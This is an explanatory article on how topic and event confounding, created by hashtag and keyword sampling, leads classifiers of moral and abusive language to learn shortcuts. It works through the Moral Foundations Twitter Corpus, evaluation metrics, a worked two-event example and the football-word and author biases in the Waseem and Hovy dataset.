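# Topic and Event Confounding in Classifiers of Moral and Harmful Content

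## What is topic confounding, and why do hashtag collections invite it?

Topic confounding is a flaw in collections of labelled text. It arises when a text's topic, such as a hurricane or football, correlates with the label a program should learn to assign, such as "hateful" or "expresses concern about harm". The program can then get many labels right by recognising the topic alone, and may stop working when the topic changes. Programs that detect moral language, abuse or dangerous requests are especially prone to this because researchers usually collect such texts by hashtag, keyword or event rather than at random.

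Suppose researchers train a program to detect concern about people coming to harm, using tweets about the 2015 Baltimore protests, which followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man, in police custody, and Hurricane Sandy, which struck the east coast of the United States in 2012. These tweets make up two of the seven parts of the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (Liscio, Dondera and colleagues, 2022) reports how many tweets in each part received each label from human readers. Of the 4,591 storm tweets, 992 were labeled as expressing care and 793 as expressing concern about harm, compared with 171 and 244 of the 5,593 protest tweets. In this data, the word "Sandy" is therefore fair evidence of concern about harm, although it is only a storm's name. If the program relied on that word, its score on further tweets from the same two sets would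 overstate its ability to detect such concern, and it would misclassify a message from a woman named Sandy who is selling her bicycle.

### How a classifier learns, and how researchers score it

A text classifier is a program that gives a text a label, or a score for how well a label fits. To build one, people read and label thousands of texts, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its output agrees with their labels as often as possible. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) examines 63 such datasets for online abuse and notes that nearly all detection systems depend on one. The training procedure uses the words and the labels but not the readers' reasons for choosing those labels, so any word that tends to appear with a label can serve as a clue.

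*Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. The tweet "Love our governor's honesty #njsandy" expresses respect for authority. A classifier that only counts words may learn to treat "governor" as a sign of such respect, and then misread a tweet that looks forward to marriage equality in New Jersey and mentions the next governor in passing. Most newer classifiers start from a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which helps them with context, but they still learn the label from the same labeled texts.

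Researchers test classifiers on texts that were not used in training. For a hate speech classifier, precision is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that are flagged. If a test set contains 100 hateful tweets and the classifier flags 80 tweets, 60 of them hateful, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 67%. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a classifier that flags everything gets a low F1 score when few tweets are hateful.

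When there are several labels, micro F1 pools all the decisions, while macro F1 averages the labels' separate scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. In one part of the Twitter corpus, nearly every tweet is nonmoral, and Liscio and colleagues report that labeling every tweet nonmoral gives a micro F1 of 92.2 out of 100 but a macro F1 of only 8.7.

AUC, the "area under the curve", is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive text a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calculating it doesn't require a cut-off between flagged and unflagged texts.

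### What the labels mean

Much of the work on moral language takes its labels from Moral Foundations Theory, which Haidt and Joseph proposed in 2004. According to *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024), the theory holds that people share a few innate moral intuitions, which each culture shapes in its own way. The original version has five of these foundations, each with a virtue and a vice. The examples below are tweets about Hurricane Sandy that Lin and colleagues quote.

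- Care/harm: compassion, and objection to suffering. One tweet sends prayers to everyone the storm affected.
- Fairness/cheating: justice and honest dealing. One accuses a corrupt press of lying about President Obama's handling of the storm.
- Loyalty/betrayal: solidarity with one's own group. One praises fellow Americans for standing strong as a nation.
- Authority/subversion: respect for leaders, law and tradition. One declares a profound respect for the governor of New Jersey.
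- Purity/degradation: regard for what is sacred, and disgust at what defiles it. One asks God to bless a group of tomb guards.

All of these are about the same storm, which shows that topic and moral content are different things. The theory is descriptive, as Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023) stress in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*. A tweet gets the authority label if it appeals to authority, whether or not the appeal is a good one.

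The labels for harmful content overlap, and researchers use them loosely. "Abuse" is the broadest, and Vidgen and Derczynski include hate speech, personal harassment, trolling, bullying and profanity in it. Hate speech is narrower. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu et al., 2024) reserves "hateful" for texts that attack, threaten or promote violence against people because of a characteristic such as race or gender, and classes other insults and swearing as "offensive". Toxicity is a loose term for rude or hostile language. Developers also build classifiers to catch harmful requests, which are messages that ask an AI system for help with something dangerous or illegal.

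### Why researchers do not sample at random

A training set built by labeling randomly drawn posts would contain almost no positive examples. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts abusive tweets at between 0.1% and 3% of the total, depending on the label. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues drew 240,000 tweets at random from those posted on 21 September 2022 and found that 0.7% were hateful on average, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

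In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger audit of the same day, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had 540,000 tweets labelled and reached a lower figure. They estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful and 0.025% were violently hateful. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, since *HateDay* counts attacks on political groups as hate, while the audit applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. At 0.29%, a random sample of 10,000 tweets contains about 29 hateful ones, and finding them with three readers per tweet, as in both studies, takes 30,000 readings.

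The scarcity of hateful tweets also means that a classifier can have a respectable AUC but very low precision. In the 2026 audit by Tonneau and colleagues, the best classifiers ranked about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2%, which is far better than chance. But because only 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a moderator who read that whole top slice would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22.

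Moral language is less rare than hate but still uncommon. Atari and colleagues had people wear recorders through the day and found moral content in 4.7% of the snippets of talk. A computer analysis of Facebook posts found it in 2.2%. A random sample therefore contains very few examples of each of the ten virtues and vices.

So researchers use focused sampling, collecting texts by hashtag, keyword, page or user where they expect to find the content they want to study. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) describe how researchers did this for several well-known abuse datasets. Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for words likely to occur with abuse. Kumar and colleagues chose Facebook pages on topics that tend to attract abuse, and 58.1% of the posts in their dataset were abusive. Davidson and colleagues started from the accounts of possibly hateful users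 and kept tweets that contained terms from a hate-speech lexicon.

These methods solve the shortage, but they also mean that the creators of the dataset largely determine its mix of topics, as Wiegand and colleagues point out. Boosted random sampling is a milder alternative that draws most of the texts at random and adds a smaller portion from a search for likely positives. Founta and colleagues built their set of 80,000 tweets this way, partly because they saw that selecting by hate words alone would bias the data. They drew 87.5% of the tweets at random and chose the other 12.5% for strongly negative sentiment and at least one offensive word.

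### How the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus came together

The corpus behind the opening example is the main training corpus for classifiers of moral language. Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues published it in 2020 in *Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus*. They give its size as 35,108 tweets, although the sizes they list for the seven subsets add up to 34,987. Fu and Rizoiu still train and test on it in *Less Is Moral* (2026). Hoover's team chose subjects that they expected to be morally charged and to appeal variously to the political left, the right, both or neither.

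| Subset | How the team selected the tweets | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| All Lives Matter | #AllLivesMatter, #BlueLivesMatter | 4,424 |
| Black Lives Matter | #BLM, #BlackLivesMatter | 5,257 |
| Baltimore protests | All tweets from cities with protests over Freddie Gray | 5,593 |
| 2016 US presidential election | Followers of Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and three newspapers | 5,358 |
| Hurricane Sandy | #HurricaneSandy, #Sandy | 4,591 |
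| #MeToo | Random subset of 12 million tweets that mention accounts linked to prominent allegations of sexual misconduct | 4,891 |
| Hate speech | Random sample from Davidson and colleagues' pool of 85.4 million tweets, which they built with a hate-speech lexicon | 4,873 |

Hashtags define three of the seven subsets, and place, followers, mentions and keywords define the others, so the subsets differ in collection method as well as subject. The method alone can change the mix of labels. Collecting tweets from whole cities brings in many that have nothing to do with a protest, which may be one reason readers marked 68% of the Baltimore tweets as nonmoral, against 29% of the storm tweets.

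These searches returned far more tweets than anyone could read. Lin and colleagues used an early version of the Sandy set, a random draw of 4,191 tweets from about 7 million with storm hashtags. For the full corpus, Hoover and colleagues found that too few tweets were moral for a purely random draw, even on such charged subjects, so they added a second filter. A program scored each tweet for each of the ten virtues and vices by comparing its wording with short lists of moral words. From each subject, the team took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for every virtue and vice, plus 500 with scores near zero. After they removed duplicates, between 4,000 and 6,000 tweets remained per subject. The filter raised the share of tweets with moral wording in each subset, but because it ran separately on each one, it left the corpus divided by subject.

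Thirteen trained undergraduates at the University of Southern California labelled the tweets. At least three of them read each tweet and marked any of the ten virtues and vices they found in it, or marked it nonmoral. Early on, they discussed their disagreements and sometimes changed a label. After that, the team asked them to aim for consistency without suppressing their own judgement, because it considered moral meaning partly subjective and thought forced agreement would hide this. A label counted as present if at least half of a tweet's readers had chosen it.

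The rule was applied to tweets with different numbers of readers. Every storm tweet had three readers, so a label needed two votes. Most election tweets had four, and two votes were still enough. Of the election labels assigned by an even number of readers, 60.7% had votes from exactly half of them. The voting may therefore explain part of the difference between subjects in how often a label occurs.

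This method has remained in use. Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) built *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* from 12 discussion boards that they expected to be of moral interest. They found moral comments too scarce for random sampling, so they drew half of each group of comments from the top 5% by a similar word score. They selected the comments on French politics using the names of presidential candidates and related terms.

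### Confounders, shortcuts and two ways to test

In the opening example, the event is a confounder, a variable that is associated with both the wording of a text and its label, and so links the two. The hurricane leads people to write "Sandy" and "New Jersey" and to express care for the victims. The names and the expressions of care then appear in the same tweets, though they have little to do with each other.

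Collecting tweets by hashtag strengthens this link because the search term appears in every tweet retrieved and in few tweets on other subjects. Cleaning the text does not necessarily remove the term. Lin and colleagues stripped user names, web links and punctuation from their storm tweets, which turned "#Sandy" into "Sandy", and that word appears in all five of their printed examples of the moral foundations. Deleting "Sandy" as well would still leave mentions of New Jersey and its governor, which are also associated with the storm.

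A feature like this is a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but not in the data people later use the classifier on. Whether "Sandy" is a shortcut therefore depends on the intended use. It may be useful for classifying more tweets about the same storm, but it is a liability for measuring moral language on Twitter in general.

The usual test, a random split, does not distinguish between these situations. Researchers shuffle all their texts, train on most of them and test on the rest, so tweets about Sandy end up in both sets. Hoover and colleagues tested their first classifiers this way ten times, each time training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth. A shortcut works as well on the test tweets as on the training tweets, which raises the score. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) observe that research on abusive language usually draws training and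 test texts from similar samples, while systems in practical use are often applied to a different mix of topics and labels.

A held-out-domain test, which evaluates a classifier on a domain absent from its training data, comes closer to that situation. A domain is any group of texts that share a topic, event, platform or source. Liscio and colleagues trained classifiers on six subsets of the Twitter corpus and tested them on the seventh, repeating this with each subset held out once. Fu and Rizoiu note that classifiers trained on labelled moral texts tend to do worse on unfamiliar material.

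Hoover and colleagues expected this. They said the name "Freddie Gray" probably carries a different moral meaning in the Black Lives Matter tweets than in the All Lives Matter tweets, and they advised anyone studying a new subject to label some tweets about it and add them to the training data.

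## How does a topic come to predict a moral label?

A causal diagram shows how a name such as "Sandy" becomes evidence of a moral value that it does not express. An arrow from one thing to another means that changing the first would change the second. The hurricane is the confounder, with one arrow to the names in a tweet and another to the tweet's moral content. A third arrow runs from the moral content to the label, since readers label what they find in the text. No arrow runs from "Sandy" to the label, so only the hurricane links the two.

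Replacing a topic word can show that it doesn't cause the moral label. If someone replaces "Sandy" with "Katrina" in a tweet that sends prayers to the storm's victims, the tweet still expresses care. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) contrast the words "Titanic" and "not" in film reviews. "Titanic" may be correlated with praise because search engines return positive reviews of famous films. Replacing it with another title doesn't change the reviewer's verdict, whereas removing "not" can reverse it.

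Most tweets mix wording about the event with wording that expresses the moral label. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) divides a text into parts by how each relates to the label and to a variable that should not affect the prediction, which here would be the event. In a tweet about a storm, the storm's name depends on the event and has no effect on the label. A general plea for kindness affects the label and could appear under any event. A prayer for people whose houses flooded depends on the event and also makes the tweet an expression of care. This overlap makes the problem hard because a classifier that ignored everything the storm influenced would ignore the prayer too.

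### What a keyword search adds

Even in a random sample of all tweets, those about Sandy would probably express care more often than the rest. Selection is a separate mechanism, in which a search can create a link that the wider population lacks. Veitch and colleagues represent selection with a variable S, where a text enters the dataset only if S = 1. Suppose a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, horror will look like a sign of quality. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, write the condition for selection bias as P(S = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(S = 1), where X is the text and Y its label. This means the chance of entering the sample depends on what the text contains or how readers would label it.

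A topic can come to predict abuse because of how researchers search for posts. Suppose 10,000 posts mention cyclists and 100 of them are abusive. Researchers search for posts that contain both "cyclist" and an insult from a list. They find 80 of the abusive posts, along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, where the insult is friendly teasing. Abuse makes up 1% of all posts about cyclists but 45% of those in the sample (80 of 179). If the rest of the training set is a random draw, in which abuse is rare, "cyclist" becomes strong evidence of abuse, much as mentions of football commentators did in one well-known dataset. A search for "cyclist" alone would have returned all 10,000 posts and left the share at 1%, so it is the insult requirement that makes the other words in the posts misleading.

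Selection also changes what the harmless examples look like. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked abuse datasets against long lists of slurs and swear words. In the lexicon-based dataset by Davidson and colleagues, 96% of the posts labelled neither abusive nor offensive contain at least one listed word, compared with 8% in the mostly random sample by Founta and colleagues. The Davidson set has only 171 harmless posts without a slur or swear word, so it gives a classifier very few examples of ordinary conversation.

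The two mechanisms can require different corrections. Veitch and colleagues prove that they produce different statistical patterns, and that a correction designed for one may fail, or discard useful information, when applied to the other.

### A worked example with two events

Suppose a training set has 1,000 posts about a protest and 1,000 about a storm, and readers have marked which ones express concern about harm.

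| Event | Harm | No harm | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 600 | 400 | "Harm" for all 1,000 |
| Storm | 100 | 900 | "No harm" for all 1,000 |

The classifier in the last column uses only the event. It labels 600 protest posts and 900 storm posts correctly, an accuracy of 75% (1,500 of 2,000). Always answering "no harm" would be right about 1,300 posts, or 65%. Of the 1,000 posts the classifier flags, 600 express harm, so its precision is 60%. It finds 600 of the 700 harm posts, a recall of 86%. Its F1 score is 0.71.

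The AUC is the share of pairs of one harm post and one no-harm post that the classifier ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. There are 700 × 1,300 = 910,000 such pairs. In 600 × 900 = 540,000 of them, the harm post comes from the protest and the no-harm post from the storm, and the classifier ranks them correctly. In 100 × 400 = 40,000 pairs, the harm post comes from the storm and the no-harm post from the protest, and the classifier ranks them incorrectly. In the remaining 330,000 pairs, both posts come from the same event and get the same score. The pooled AUC is therefore (540,000 + 165,000) / 910,000, or 0.77.

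These scores could be mistaken for those of a mediocre but working detector. Within either event, the classifier gives every post the same score, so the AUC is 0.50 and the classifier cannot tell a protest post that expresses harm from one that doesn't.

On a new protest where only 10% of posts express harm, the classifier flags every post, so its accuracy is 10%. Its AUC is 0.50 within both the new event and the old one, which means it could not recognise harm in the old event either.

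### The same gap in a real classifier

Real classifiers use relevant content as well as topic, so the gap between their pooled and within-domain scores is smaller. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured this gap in medicine in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained an image classifier on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave a pooled AUC of 0.861.

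The trained classifier scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the National Institutes of Health. Classifiers trained on a single hospital system had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on their own hospital's X-rays. Pooling the data had therefore raised the overall score while adding almost nothing to the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital.

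The classifier scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana. The within-hospital scores suggest that it did about as well there as at the original hospitals, and that 0.931 was misleading, which made the drop look large. The Indiana score is a rough estimate, however, because the set has only 39 pneumonia cases (the 95% interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885).

Zech and colleagues then tested the cause. They drew new training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital system, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and changed only how the cases were divided between the two. Making pneumonia much more common at one hospital raised the scores on other X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on those from Indiana.

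Within-domain AUC is easy to calculate and needs no new data, but the same flaw can occur on a smaller scale within a domain. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also recognise which department within Mount Sinai had taken an X-ray, and departments differ in how many sick patients they see. Similarly, a classifier could score an AUC above 0.50 on the citywide Baltimore tweets just by separating protest tweets from everyday chat.

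### Confounding shift

What changed between the old protest and the new one has a formal definition. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, define confounding shift as

P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z),

where Y is the label and Z is the confounder, in their case the source of a text. In the worked example, P(harm | protest) is 0.6 in training and 0.1 in use.

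Confounding shift is easy to mistake for other changes between training and use. If people start to use new slang, the distribution of texts changes, which Landeiro and Culotta list as covariate shift. The overall share of harm posts can also rise or fall. Confounding shift can occur without either change. If the two events in the example swap rates, so that 10% of protest posts and 60% of storm posts express harm, the total share of harm posts is still 35% and each event still supplies half the data. But the classifier's accuracy drops from 75% to 25% and its pooled AUC from 0.77 to 0.23. Ding and colleagues hold the same two totals fixed in their simulations, so that any loss comes only from the changed link between the confounder and the label.

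Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, describes the link between topic and label with a single number, α. In an invented set of restaurant reviews, "pizza, positive" and "sushi, negative" each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the two opposite pairings each have probability (1 − α)/4. A review that mentions pizza is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, which is 75% if α is 0.5, among reviewers who prefer pizza, and 25% if α is −0.5, among reviewers who prefer sushi. The link reverses even though "pizza" means the same thing to both groups, whereas "delicious" could become a sign of a bad review only if the language changed. This is why links that come from a common cause tend to be less reliable than links that come from meaning.

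Pretrained language models have this problem too. Veitch and colleagues trained one, BERT, to predict whether Amazon shoppers found a review helpful, using data in which 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful. When they tested the model on data in which 80% of positive reviews were helpful, its accuracy fell below chance. Ding and colleagues found smaller losses in accuracy in simulations on hospital notes and on hate speech from two sources. Classifiers built on Llama 2, a large language model, lost accuracy about half as fast in some settings as those built on a smaller model. However, they lost it only slightly more slowly than classifiers that recorded which words were present.

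### Why training favours the topic

A classifier could in principle learn the moral content and ignore the event, but gradient descent, the usual training method, makes this less likely. At each small step, it measures the classifier's errors on some of the texts and adjusts the numerical weights in the direction that reduces those errors fastest. Nearly every storm tweet contains "Sandy" and only a few contain "heartbreaking", so far more tweets contribute to the weight on "Sandy". Once the classifier can predict most of the labels from the event, the remaining errors are small and do little to make it learn anything else.

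Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, prove that linear networks, the simplest kind, learn a feature faster when it belongs to a bigger cluster of examples. The error tied to a feature shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where t is training time, η is the step size and λ is larger for features of bigger clusters. A feature with twice the λ takes half the time to learn. Features of bigger clusters also keep more influence on the output after training.

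A classifier's reliance on a feature depends on how easy the feature is to detect, as well as how often it occurs with the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. They built artificial data in which one feature matched the label 90% of the time and another was less reliable but much more prominent. Networks with nonlinear layers could come to rely more on the less reliable feature, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. An event's name is highly available because it is the same word each time, whereas people express care in many different ways.

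A network can fail to learn the right rule even when it has enough data to do so. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) study a task where the label depends on whether two inputs match, but a third input, the shortcut, almost always agrees with the label. They prove that a small network learns the shortcut first, exponentially fast, and that this suppresses the real rule even with enough examples to learn that rule in isolation. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and 0% where it fails. The proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the dimension of the data grows. Their simulations suggest that, with a steady supply of exceptions, the network eventually learns the rule too, though it retains the shortcut. The worked example above is closer to this milder case, since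 500 of its 2,000 posts are exceptions to the link between event and label.

Researchers disagree about why networks prefer shortcuts. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) attributes the preference to standard training, which tends to maximise the margin between classes. In its experiments, a network used the shortcut for most examples and memorised the rest, although another feature predicted every label. Lim and colleagues find that the preference can persist when they control the margin, so the margin can't be the whole explanation. Almost all of this work uses toy data, small networks or images. It explains why a classifier would rely on the topic, but doesn't measure how much pretrained text classifiers do.

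More posts about the same events won't remove the shortcut. With 100,000 posts per event instead of 1,000, harm would still appear in 60% of the protest posts and 10% of the storm posts, and predicting from the event alone would still give 75% accuracy. The extra posts may teach the classifier more about how people express harm, but the event still helps when the wording is ambiguous, so the classifier that best fits the data still uses it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same observation about much larger datasets. Posts about other events are more useful. If researchers add the second protest, with its 10% harm, words common to both protests, such as "police" and "march", coincide with harm in 35% of posts instead of 60%.

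### What counts as spurious

Researchers often call links like the one between "Sandy" and care "spurious", but they disagree on what the word means. Geirhos and colleagues write of "shortcuts" instead, and identify them by test results alone. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with stars always in the top right or bottom left corner. The network learned the positions. They describe the intended solution as "in the eye of the beholder", because rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all fitted the training pictures, and nothing in those pictures showed which rule the researchers wanted.

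Eisenstein compares two other definitions of a spurious correlation. Under the definition Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021, any link between a single word and a label is spurious, because context can always reverse the word's effect. By that standard, "amazing" is as suspect as "pizza". Under the causal definition, a link is spurious if changing the word would not change the label, which applies to "pizza" but not to "amazing". Eisenstein shows that neither definition implies the other. If half of the good reviews and half of the bad ones contained a negation, "delicious" would predict nothing by itself, yet swapping it for "disgusting" would still flip the meaning of a sentence. He recommends concentrating on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change it, and he argues that finding them takes knowledge of the subject, since the correlations don't identify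 them.

Joshi and colleagues distinguish between a word's necessity, which is how likely the label is to change if the word is removed, and its sufficiency, which is how likely adding the word is to produce the label where it was absent. They count a feature as spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. "Sandy" is neither necessary nor sufficient. In the tweet that praises the governor's honesty, "governor" is necessary but not sufficient, because replacing it with "plumber" removes the respect for authority, but adding "governor" to another tweet does not create it.

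Their experiments show why the difference matters in practice. A model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy hardly changed when they erased an irrelevant feature, a planted "!!", from its internal representation, but fell sharply when they erased the overlap in wording between the two sentences, which is necessary but not sufficient for the judgment. A method that safely removes "Sandy" might therefore reduce accuracy if it also removes "governor".

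All of these definitions can classify the storm's name as a shortcut, at least for a classifier meant to work on text about other events. They differ on words that carry some of the moral meaning. This disagreement remains unresolved, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) criticizes the field for lacking a precise definition to separate core features from shortcuts.

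### When the topic is a fair clue

A classifier is sometimes right to use the topic. Suppose a platform wants to predict labels for more posts about the same protest and storm, and the rates of harm stay at 60% and 10%. If a post's wording is twice as common among harm posts as among others, it doubles the odds of harm. This raises the probability from 60% to 75% for a post about the protest, and from 10% to 18% for one about the storm. A classifier that gave both posts the same score would make worse predictions. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by counting as bias only the reliance on a shortcut beyond that of the best possible classifier. In experiments by Veitch and colleagues, models trained to ignore the misleading variable did somewhat worse on data like their training data, because the variable helped predict the labels there.

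That defence holds only if the rates stay the same and the goal is prediction. A researcher may instead want to know whether people express more concern about harm during protests than during storms. The event-only classifier would report harm in 100% of protest posts and none of the storm posts, when the true figures are 60% and 10%. A classifier that used the event only to settle doubtful cases would still give identical sentences different scores depending on the event, so the expected difference between the events would be built into the measurement meant to test for it.

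## What did abuse datasets teach their classifiers?

The best-documented topic shortcut in abuse detection comes from a set of tweets that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports that Waseem and Hovy collected 130,000 tweets containing at least one of 17 terms they considered hateful. They labelled a sample of about 16,000 as racist, sexist or neither, and a student of gender studies then reviewed the labels.

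Collecting tweets by keyword or hashtag search was normal at the time. *Hate Speech Detection* (2018) compiles seven public sets of English tweets labelled for hate speech, all collected this way. At least four of the seven reuse tweets that Waseem and colleagues had labelled, so a flaw in that data could affect a large part of the field.

Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious of the dataset because classifiers did too well on it. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains an abusive word such as "scum", from implicit abuse, which relies on stereotypes, sarcasm or jokes. Implicit abuse should be harder to detect because it has no telltale words. To check this, they trained the same simple classifier, FastText, on six datasets and scored it with random splits.

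| Dataset | Source | Sampling | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abuse | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | Boosted random | 9.6% | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta | Twitter | Boosted random | 14.1% | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi | Various | Boosted random | 31.9% | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner | Various | Focused | 14.3% | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem | Twitter | Focused | 35.3% | 44.4% | 80.5 |
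| Kumar | Facebook | Focused | 58.1% | 32.7% | 70.4 |

The classifier scored lower on datasets where less of the abuse was explicit, except on the Waseem and Hovy data. Less than half of the abuse in that dataset is explicit, but the classifier scored almost nine points higher on it than on the Warner data, where slightly more than half is explicit.

### Which words predicted abuse

To find out what the classifier could be using, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the words in each dataset by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated. Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, give the formula as

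PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ],

where w is the word and c the label. Suppose 35% of 10,000 tweets are abusive and 100 tweets contain "football". If the word had nothing to do with abuse, about 35 of those 100 tweets would be abusive. If 90 are, the ratio is 90/35, or about 2.6, and its logarithm is positive. A PMI of zero means that the word carries no information about the label.

For a single label, this is the same as ranking words by the share of tweets containing them that have the label. A word that occurs only once, in an abusive tweet, gets the highest possible score, so the ranking is informative only for words that occur fairly often.

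In the nearly random sample by Founta and colleagues, the top ten words are all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy data, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" and "driver" are also in the top ten. Many of the tweets are about whether women should commentate on football, and many of those are sexist. The dataset contains few harmless tweets about sport to balance them.

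Other focused datasets have similar problems. In the Warner data, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the strongest signs of abuse because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" in that data are in abusive posts. In the Kumar data, common Arabic first names are associated with abuse.

The exact ranking depends on how researchers compute it. Wich and colleagues ranked words separately for sexism and racism, and their top ten for sexism includes "women", "girls" and "kat" but none of the football words. "Kat" probably refers to someone on an Australian television show that, according to Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, was the subject of most of the sexist tweets. The top words for racism include "islam", "muslims" and "quran". Both rankings contain many words that name a subject without insulting anyone.

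A high PMI shows only that a classifier could use a word. To test whether a classifier did, Wiegand and colleagues ran one trained on the Waseem and Hovy data on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged at most about 5% to be abusive. At least about 325 of the 350 flagged tweets were therefore not abusive, so the classifier's precision was at most about 7%.

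They also measured how much such words contributed to the original score. From the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, they picked 25 that seemed unrelated to it and deleted them from the training and test tweets. F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7, although these words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary. Deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered F1 to 76.3. The search terms helped the classifier because each one had collected tweets from a different conversation. For example, "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abuse, while "gamergate", the name of an online controversy about women and video games, was associated with harmless tweets.

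These drops probably understate how much the classifier relied on topic. The researchers looked for topic words only among the top 100, and, as with "Sandy", deleting some words leaves others that indicate the topic. Even without the 25 words, the classifier scored higher on this dataset than on the Warner data, which has more explicit abuse.

### Three authors

The dataset has another flaw, which Wiegand and colleagues call author bias. An account with the display name "Vile Islam" wrote 1,915 of the racist tweets, or 99%. Two other accounts wrote 2,268 of the sexist tweets, or more than 70%. Wich and colleagues found the same concentration in this dataset, but no comparable concentration in the three other English datasets for which they could check authorship.

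On a random split, a classifier that recognises one account's subjects and phrasing can find nearly every racist tweet without learning anything general about racism. Two research teams had also given their classifiers information about each tweet's author. This improved the scores, but both teams tested only on this dataset.

Author and topic are hard to separate here. If one person who writes about Islam produced almost all the racist tweets, a classifier could identify them by either the topic or that person's style, and removing one cue would leave the other. The label "racist" is also misleading about what a classifier can learn from these tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber note that most of them are anti-Muslim, and that two spellings of the best-known slur against Black people appear in only 4 and 10 tweets across this dataset and a follow-up by Waseem.

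Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author and adding random tweets that contain the suspicious words. Random tweets about football are rarely sexist, so adding them would weaken the link between football and sexism in the data. The researchers warn that this would not fully repair the Waseem and Hovy dataset, since other words are biased too.

### Testing six datasets on each other

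A quirk such as the football commentators should appear in only one dataset, so a classifier that relies on it should do badly on the others. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on the other five, combining all types of abuse into one label. The table gives macro F1, with the random-split scores in bold.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
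|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

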